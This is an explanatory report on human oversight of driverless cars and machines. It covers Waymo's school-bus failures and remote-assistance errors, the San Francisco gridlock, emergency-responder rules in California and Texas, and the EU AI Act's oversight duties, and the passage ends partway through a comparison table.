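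Waymo traced the behaviour to its own software in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form carmakers use to notify the agency of a recall. Its cars already had a feature to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could mistakenly detect that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the stop arm.

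Engineers found the fault in October. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. With the new software, a car no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The fault that Waymo described probably does not explain what happened on 12 January, because every affected car had the update by mid-November. That car stopped and waited, as it was meant to after the update, until the agent answered. The recall report does not mention any change to remote assistance.

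Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts, but the company refused because it believed the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district wanted a halt only while school buses were running. He argues that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars or used online bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from the buses.

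The district's request seems reasonable. Waymo would have lost a few hours of business a day until someone outside the company had checked the repair. In Waymo's defence, some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses. Education Week (2026) reports that some of the security videos show human drivers doing this alongside the automated cars.

### What was wrong with the question

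The prompt combined two questions, so "No" could have meant either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The NTSB has not published what the agent saw or whether the agent could answer "unsure".

The car should also need much stronger evidence to leave than to stay, because a wrong "no" can send it towards children crossing the road, whereas a wrong "yes" keeps it waiting unnecessarily.

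If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a minute unnecessarily, the car should set off only when the chance that the signals are active is below about one in 1,000. If that chance starts at 50 per cent and agents get one such question in 100 wrong, a single "no" reduces it to 1 per cent, which is still ten times too high. A second, independent "no" would reduce it to about one in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and two agents looking at the same unclear picture might well make the same mistake.

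Waymo told Markey that its driving system is "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe", and that it tests this in every software release. In its example, an agent proposes a route around an obstacle, and the car waits because its sensors detect a cyclist about to enter that route. Such a check can work because the car has its own information about the cyclist.

It gives much less protection when the agent's answer is a statement of fact. The car in Austin may have had a clear path past the bus, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The car had sent the question because its software was uncertain about the signals, or at least needed confirmation, so it may have had no firm information with which to reject the answer. Waymo argued in the recall report that its cars can still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. This ability would protect a child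 in plain view more than one who runs out from behind another car.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven replies, concludes that the incident casts doubt on the industry's assurances about unsafe advice. This is fair, especially for the broadest assurance, from Zoox, which wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". No company can guarantee that in every case, because a car requests help when its software may be unable to determine what the real situation is.

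In Austin, a remote agent's answer to a question about a bus was apparently enough to set the car moving. An industrial robot, by contrast, must receive a separate command to restart after an emergency stop, and that rule suggests a better design. Waymo could let a single agent prolong a stop for a school bus but not end it while the car's cameras still detect a stop arm or flashing lights. Some cars would then wait too long behind parked buses, but a second agent could release those cars.

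### Latency, location, licences and workload

Markey's office suggests other possible explanations for the wrong answer, including a slow connection and an agent without a US driving licence. The office collected figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. A dash means its report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
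| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

These delays matter most in remote driving. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make it dangerous. In that time a car covers almost 9 metres at 65 mph, and about 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff can take direct control of a car in traffic, but unfortunately it gave no figure for its delays.

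Latency is an unlikely cause of the Austin error. With Waymo's typical American delay, the agent would have seen a picture 0.15 seconds old, and the answer would have taken another 0.15 seconds to reach the car. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so an old picture could explain the answer only if the delay was much longer, perhaps long enough that the picture showed the bus before it turned on its signals. The NTSB has not published data on the connection, so it could have failed badly.

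About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences, a practice Markey's office criticises. None of the other six companies uses agents abroad. The agent in this incident, however, was in Michigan. The NTSB has not reported which licence the agent held, but the prompt was about what the bus was doing, so answering it depended more on good eyesight and a clear picture than on knowledge of Texas traffic law.

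Workload is harder to assess. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Waymo called its figures a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not material to judging its driving system.

The number of agents Waymo needs depends on how often its cars need help and for how long. Its cars were driving four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If they needed an agent for 30 seconds every 50 miles, roughly four agents could handle the work. If they needed one for a minute every five miles, 70 agents would not be enough. These averages don't account for surges in demand, such as when many cars stop at once.

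Companies can release figures of this kind without obvious damage. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent by 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These figures show how the reasons for remote help have changed, but not how often the cars need it.

That leaves the interface and the agent's own judgement as the most likely explanations. Four cars had passed the bus before the agent answered, and the agent may have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the signals were off. Some of those cars may also have blocked the Waymo's view of the bus. Waymo measures its agents by "correctness and handling time", and measuring handling time may encourage quick answers. These explanations are guesses until the NTSB publishes what was on the agent's screen.

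The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. An audit of training and procedures can't measure how often agents are wrong. Markey had also asked for a description of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, but Waymo classed this information as confidential. Waymo did not mention the Austin incident in its letter of 17 February, five weeks after it happened. The NTSB published its account of the incident two weeks after the letter.

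### More incidents after the fix

Two days after the agent's wrong answer, another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on a special-needs route. The district had counted about two dozen incidents by then, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The NTSB is also looking into a case on 25 March, Waymos that drove past lowered railway crossing arms, and one that went the wrong way on a university campus (Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

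In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the 2025 update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

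The update may have worked better than this suggests. The original fault affected the cars for about two months, and the period since then is much longer. If there had been ten incidents in those two months and 20 in the next ten months, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen from five to two. Without the total, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can work out the rates. It is also unclear how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent. The update could have fixed the original fault completely and still left the cars vulnerable to wrong answers from remote agents.

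Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If so, something has probably improved, though schools were closed for part of that time and police can issue citations only for violations that somebody reports.

Later that month, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one followed 11 incidents in closed motorway lanes, after which California barred Waymo from its motorways and the company stopped motorway trips nationwide. The other recall covers cars that, as with the school buses, did not stay stopped when the law required it, in this case when police were directing traffic by hand. Waymo had not yet found a remedy for this problem.

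### Waymo's crash record

Although Waymo's cars have passed school buses illegally, they crash much less often than human drivers. The company's latest comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo uses the average crash rate of human drivers in the areas where it operates to calculate how many crashes they would have had over the same distance. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault. The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

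| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

The 95 per cent figure is based on only about three crashes. A fleet with a true average as high as nine could have had three by chance, but nine would still be 85 per cent below the human figure. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found a similar reduction, with 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

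Waymo produces the comparison itself, and some safety advocates call its data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). The human average also includes drivers who were drunk, speeding or on their phones, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. US crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so only about three deaths would be expected over this distance.

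Even so, the reduction is probably real and large. One problem with Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving is that drivers choose when to switch it on. Waymo's cars have no driver to take over in difficult conditions, although the company decides where and when they operate.

The crash record is much less informative about school buses. A car that passes a loading bus without hitting anyone does not appear in it. Collisions with children at bus stops are rare among human drivers too, so a fleet could be unusually dangerous around buses and still have an excellent overall record. Koopman complains that Waymo had already tried twice to fix the problem and failed. He questions how anyone can be confident the next time a company announces a fix, and low crash rates don't resolve that doubt.

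They also reflect the combined performance of the cars and their remote agents. Agents make the fleet safer only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. To check this, regulators would need to know how often an agent's answer changes what a car does, and how often that answer is wrong.

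## Waymo in San Francisco: when many driverless cars stop at once

The Austin incident began with a query from one car. Three weeks earlier, on 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many Waymo cars to send queries at about the same time. Agents could not answer quickly enough, and cars stood in the road while traffic built up around them.

### The power cut

A substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights on major roads. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* describes videos of Waymo cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on.

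Drivers are supposed to treat an intersection with dark signals as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars do the same, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests arrived in "a concentrated spike" that created a backlog, and the slow answers added to the congestion.

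The 7,000 crossings show that the software could usually handle a dark signal, but Waymo did not report how many cars got stuck or for how long. If one crossing in 100 had involved a long wait, about 70 cars would have blocked a lane at some point in the day.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the power cut might have disabled the mobile networks, so that no car could reach an agent, or that the cars might have rejected the agents' suggestions. He also suspected that companies were bad at sorting and assigning requests when there were too many to handle. Waymo's account supports the overload explanation but does not describe how the company managed its queue.

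Some robotaxis were blocking others. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on cars that cannot move until the one in front does. Freeing the front car first would be better, but to do that, the system has to identify which cars are blocking which.

When city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service. It had its cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves, and resumed service a day later. It also began updating its software to give every car information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively", which presumably means with fewer requests for confirmation.

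### Why 70 agents can be enough on most days

The 70 or so agents Waymo had on duty in February 2026 may be plenty for its 3,000 cars on an ordinary day. The examples below use assumed figures.

If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can clear 8,400 requests an hour. If a power cut makes 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes, 12,000 requests arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour.

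The number of waiting cars does not grow forever, because a waiting car does not send another request. Suppose each car drives for five minutes after an answer before needing another. The agents release 140 cars a minute, so about 700 cars are driving at any moment and the other 300 are standing still. If the scenes are confusing and each request takes a minute instead, many more cars stand still.

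| Assumed time per request | Cars released per minute | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 140 | 700 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 70 | 350 | 650 | 9.3 minutes |

If each request takes twice as long, the average stop becomes more than four times as long. In a real city the stopped cars would also obstruct the others, which would probably produce more requests.

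Average demand is a poor guide to how many agents a company needs, because it reveals little about how often many cars need help at the same time. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs an agent 1 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons such as a double-parked van in one street and a fallen branch in another. On average, 30 agents would be busy, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, and the number would almost never reach 70.

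If a power cut made 1,000 of these cars need an agent 10 per cent of the time, the company would need about 120 agents instead of the usual 30. Ten hours of this a year would raise the annual average only to 30.1, so a manager who looked at the average would see no reason to hire more agents.

The agents also serve every city at once. This is efficient when each city has its own small problems, but a power cut in San Francisco could slow the answers to cars in Phoenix. The 70 agents include Waymo's Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and the emergency services and would be busy with that work in a disaster.

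Reducing the number of requests is often easier than adding staff. In the example, Waymo would need 100 agents to keep up with 12,000 requests an hour. If the cars sent half as many requests, the existing 70 agents could handle more than they received. Waymo's software change therefore addresses the right problem. But it also removes a human check from some crossings, which may make them more dangerous.

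Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup capacity for a catastrophic failure. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal. This seems right, because 1,000 cars that all freeze can block a city's main roads, rather than just being a nuisance as 50 would be.

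### What happened after the software change

San Francisco had two more large disruptions in 2026. On 4 July, dozens of Waymos became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), which reported no injuries.

Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transport secretary that the cars had become stuck in traffic lanes and eventually brought traffic to a standstill. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Lurie wants companies to prove they can handle such situations before they deploy their cars. Two days earlier, Uber had blamed Waymo for many of the obstructions, though Uber competes with Waymo for passengers. Waymo replied that it had served World Cup matches and the Super Bowl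 successfully.

Then, in November, several Waymos got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Waymo paused its service in the city again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Neither event tested the change Waymo made after the power cut, because the causes were crowds and flooding. The update gave the cars information about one kind of emergency, and they may now cross dark intersections without trouble, but they still stopped in large numbers in two other kinds. A human driver who has never seen a flooded street can usually work out that turning round is better than waiting in the water. By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described its cars as still encountering situations they were not prepared for.

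A more general remedy would be to limit how long a car may wait. If no agent has answered within, say, 30 seconds, the car could turn into a quieter street or park at the kerb, whatever the cause of the delay. This would not have helped in the Presidio once the traffic around the cars had stopped moving, and Waymo would have had to keep its cars away before the crowds left.

### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

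A Level 4 vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, which the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* defines as a "stable and stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision. A car standing in the middle of an intersection is stable and stopped, so it could meet most of this definition while blocking an ambulance.

The definition does not require the car to compare options, although the word "minimal" suggests that it has found the safest one available. Smith has been trying for four years to have a minimum standard added to the SAE levels. He says that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it merely pauses in an active lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. On that view, the agent's role is roughly that of the person on standby in a Level 3 car.

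Another problem with the Texas rule is that it requires a car to be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition only if its driving system *fails*. A Waymo waiting for an agent to confirm that it can cross has arguably not failed, because the system is working as designed and is still set to continue the trip. The car could therefore wait in the road for a long time without the requirement applying.

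A stopped car can be hit by another vehicle, cause drivers to swerve into the next lane, hold up a fire engine, or trap its passenger somewhere dangerous. Most of these harms would not appear in Waymo's crash record. For example, a crash database would not include a patient whose condition worsened because an ambulance arrived five minutes late.

Staff can reduce these risks by getting cars out of the road quickly, but a crash in October 2023 showed that moving a stopped car can be far worse than leaving it in place. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

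Cruise told NHTSA that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. It therefore pulled the car over, which is usually sensible after a light side impact because it clears the lane for other traffic. Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay where they were after a crash of this kind. Regulators took away its permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, as Insurance Journal reports.

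After any collision, a driverless car that wrongly moves may kill a person beneath it, while one that wrongly stays still blocks a lane until someone arrives. The car should therefore stay still unless its software has strong evidence that nobody is underneath or touching the car. At a dark traffic light, the car has not hit anybody, so there is much less reason for it to stay in the road.

### What a passenger can do

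A Waymo passenger can end a ride early with a "pull over" button on the car's screen or in the app, or contact the company's support staff. Unlike an emergency stop, the button lets the car keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. This is normally safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but it does not help a passenger who sees the car heading for something it has not detected.

Sherman Watson was sitting in a Waymo late one night in May 2026 when two people attacked it and shattered the windscreen in front of him. Barmann reports that for about ten minutes Watson feared for his life and could not sound the horn or persuade customer service to move the car.

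The car had probably stopped because people were in its way. Stopping protects pedestrians, but it also lets anyone hold a driverless car in place by standing in front of it. A human driver could have reversed, sounded the horn or driven off slowly.

Giving passengers a control that made the car drive at people would be dangerous, since a drunk or angry passenger could use it too. A horn would be much safer. Waymo could also let specially trained agents drive the car away from attackers at walking pace, using a tool like the one that can move a stopped car off a fast road. The agent would have to weigh the passenger's safety against that of the attackers and anyone else nearby, which is hard to do through a camera.

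Passengers who are asleep cannot use any control. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. Sleeping in a taxi is reasonable, and a taxi driver can turn round and shake a passenger awake, but a remote employee may be unable to tell sleep from a medical emergency and have to send someone to check.

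### How police and firefighters reach someone

A police officer can wave a human driver out of the way, but to move an empty robotaxi, the officer has to get the car to respond to the gesture, reach someone at the company, or move the car by hand. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told developers to stop driverless cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the agency as saying that a car that cannot deal safely with emergency crews "is a danger to the general public". KLVI's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reported that the agency wanted changes by the end of the month.

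California had already adopted detailed rules in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. The provisions on emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. They give the emergency services three ways to intervene:

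- They can speak to someone at the company, through a telephone line or a voice device in the car. In either case a person has to answer within 30 seconds, and must be able to immobilise the car, make it move as directed or let the officials move it.
- If the car has an onboard override system for moving it by hand, police and firefighters must have access to it, and the company has to train them.
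- They can send the company an "emergency geofencing message", which names an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet.

The geofencing message is the most useful of these when many cars are involved, because one official can redirect all of them without speaking to an agent about each. The company must issue the instruction within two minutes, but officials must still send the message early because cars already stuck in traffic cannot obey it.

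The rules were three days old when the cars got stuck in the Presidio. They may not have been usable there yet, because a company has 30 business days to set up the system after officials give notice that they want to use it.

### What changes in California in 2028

The April rules did not require companies to send anyone to the scene. Writing for an association of Californian cities, Conklin (2026) complained in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that this could leave emergency crews to deal with a stalled car themselves. A new law, SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, will fill this gap when it takes effect on 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the text.

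Companies will have to send a technician immediately when a car is blocking traffic and needs help on site, or when the emergency services ask for one. If a shared fault stops a large part of the fleet, they must also tell local authorities where the cars are. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. A draft described by the California Assembly would have required companies to remove a car within five minutes if it could still drive.

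Under SB 1246, a company will also need enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that its own planning identifies, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request for support. An earlier version required one remote worker for every three cars. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that such a ratio ignores how often cars need help. This is a good objection, because the ratio would have meant 1,000 workers for 3,000 cars, ten times as many as the assumed power cut would require, and would have given a company no incentive to reduce how often its cars need help.

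However, the final text lets each company estimate its own peak. Before December 2025, Waymo might in good faith have based its estimate on the smaller power cuts it had handled. Regulators could give all companies the same scenarios to plan for, such as half a city without traffic lights for ten hours. The staffing duty also lapses when a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control cuts off the cars. This exemption is understandable because agents cannot help cars they cannot reach, but an earthquake could easily cause such a failure. The cars would then have to cope without help, and the capacity rule does not improve their ability to do so.

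The law will at least produce better evidence. Companies must report every quarter on immobilised cars, obstructions and how quickly their technicians arrive, and the state will publish summary statistics for each company.

### The lighter rules in Texas

Texas has required companies to hold a state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles since 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to robotaxis that blocked emergency crews.

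| | California, since July 2026 | California, from July 2028 | Texas, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | Answer within 30 seconds | Same | A support specialist must be available. The statute sets no time limit |
| Moving a car | Staff must be able to move it or let officials do so | A technician must also set out immediately on request | The company files instructions for removing and towing it |
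| Surges in requests | No capacity requirement in the statute | Capacity for the company's own estimated peak, and staff to respond immediately | No capacity requirement in the statute |

Texas requires driverless car companies to file a plan that tells emergency crews how to contact the company's staff, tow the car and recognise whether the automated driving system is on. A plan helps firefighters who have read it, but they have many companies to learn about. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans, including those from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. California's 30-second rule is easier for firefighters, who only have to press a button or call a number.

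Texas also sets a high threshold for enforcement. If a company's authorisation and paperwork are in order, the state can restrict or suspend it only if a vehicle is unsafe and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Even then, the company first gets a reasonable period to correct the fault. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) describes the injury threshold for police officers and defines serious bodily injury as one involving death, a substantial risk of death, permanent disfigurement or lasting impairment.

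A car that blocks an ambulance might meet that test if the delay endangered the patient, but fifty cars that block an ordinary street for an hour probably would not. Texas also does not allow its cities to make their own rules about how driverless cars operate.

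## The EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

California and Texas have written rules specifically for driverless vehicles. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of any AI system that it classes as high-risk. As of December 2026, this duty does not yet bind anyone, and it will apply to cars, drones and factory robots only through other laws.

### What Article 14 requires

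The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly concerns the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. One example of such misuse is a driver holding a phone above the steering wheel.

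Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider might therefore try to sell a system that is hard to supervise, with instructions in the manual for the deployer to supervise it. A regulator could object that nobody can oversee such a system effectively, but the article gives no test for deciding who is right.

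The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column illustrates each ability with a case, though none of these cases fell under the Act.

| The overseer must be able to | A case where this went wrong |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Ford's manual did not mention that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph |
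| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Autopilot drivers looked away more around alerts as the month went on |
| Interpret its output correctly | No alarm in the 737 MAX cockpit identified MCAS |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The crew of flight 302 switched off the trim motor but could not wind the stabiliser back by hand |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Waymo cars in San Francisco halted in traffic lanes |

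The requirement about overreliance, which the Act calls automation bias, is the weakest, because people can know that they tend to trust a machine too much and still stop watching it. The words "safe state" strengthen the stop requirement, since a button that makes a two-legged robot fall on somebody would not satisfy it. However, Article 14 sets no time limit, so a provider could give the overseer a clear display and a working stop button but too few seconds to use them.

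The last paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The Act has no similar rule for physical machines.

### What the deployer must arrange

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

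*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) found that the draft law put little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. Article 26 partly answers this criticism by requiring someone to choose and support the overseers. The word "authority" matters most in a warehouse or control room, where a supervisor who stops a machine may have to explain the lost output to a manager.

Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no limit on how many machines one person may watch. The Act's separate duty on AI literacy is also now weaker. Since July 2026, organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

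### When the duties start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption reasonably spares manufacturers from redesigning products they already sell, but it could discourage improvements. For example, a manufacturer that wants to replace a confusing display may have to consider whether the change is large enough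 to end the exemption.

### Which machines the Act reaches

AI in a product is high-risk if the product is covered by Annex I and requires assessment by an outside body, and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. The July amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. Software that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient does not count.

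Annex I has two sections, and Article 14 applies directly only to products in Section A. The table follows the amended list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*. The table's last row concerns Annex III, as described in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on robots and AI in critical infrastructure.

| AI in | Where the Act lists it | How the oversight requirements reach it |
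|---|---|---|
| Lifts, toys, medical devices, cableways | Annex I, Section A | Directly, from August 2028 |
| Cars, lorries, motorcycles, tractors | Annex I, Section B | Through vehicle rules |
| Drones | Annex I, Section B | Through aviation rules |
| Trains, ships' equipment | Annex I, Section B | Through rail and marine rules |
| Industrial robots and other machinery | Annex I, Section B, since July 2026 | Through the Machinery Regulation, by August 2028 |
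| Running road traffic, water, gas, heating or electricity networks | Annex III | Directly, from December 2027 |

This means, rather oddly, that Article 14 will apply directly to AI safety components in lifts but not to driverless taxis. It may also apply directly to AI that controls traffic lights.

The aviation entry covers only unmanned aircraft, not crewed airliners. MCAS would probably have fallen outside the Act anyway, since it applied fixed rules to sensor readings. The Act still affects aviation more widely, because the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. The July amendment extended this duty to more parts of aviation law.

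During negotiations over the amendment, the European Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, reported no support among its members for such a "radical change" in an April 2026 negotiating document. The final law moved only machinery. The stated reason was that manufacturers would otherwise face overlapping rules under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

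Robot makers will still face human oversight requirements after the transfer. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. This is a stricter duty than the one for aviation, where the Commission only has to take the requirements into account.

Article 26, however, is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over, although the requirements for the machine itself are. The AI Act will therefore require a hospital to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk medical device, but will not require a factory to do so for a high-risk robot. Factories still have duties under workplace safety law, and EU countries can make their own rules to protect people who use machinery.

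### Supervising autonomous machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive in January 2027. It covers robots and driverless warehouse vehicles but not type-approved cars or most aircraft. Its version of human oversight for machines that move around by themselves is called the supervisory function.

CEMA, Europe's farm machinery association, explains in *The new machinery regulation is published* that an autonomous machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. The supervisor can be elsewhere, and the industrial networking company HMS Networks stresses the need for a safe remote stop. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

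This requirement is much more specific than Article 14. A manufacturer cannot meet it with a well-written manual alone, because somebody must be able to receive an alert. The machine must also keep its own safety functions working when a supervisor gives it a command, so a mistaken "start" should not drive it into a person.

Other requirements cover hazards a designer could easily forget. A machine that drives itself to a charging station must not hit anyone on the way, and a steering failure must not make it unsafe. The manufacturer's instructions must also describe the machine's intended travel and working areas and its danger zones.

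### UN rules for cars

The UN Economic Commission for Europe hosts the forum where governments agree common vehicle rules. Its Regulation No. 171 covers the kind of driver assistance that Autopilot provides. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn them if not. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the forum adopted a new series of amendments to the regulation in June.

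At the same meetings, the forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, provides matching rules that other countries, such as the United States, can adopt into their own systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports that the forum also amended about ninety older regulations so that they work for automated vehicles, including future designs without a steering wheel or pedals.

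Because there is no driver to monitor, the new rules focus on the manufacturer. The proposed global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a safety management system and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle can safely perform the whole driving task. It must then monitor the vehicles in use and report what it finds.

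A concrete requirement from each set of rules shows how differently they assign the work:

| Rules | Example of a requirement | Who does the overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A means of halting the system in a safe state | People whom the deployer assigns |
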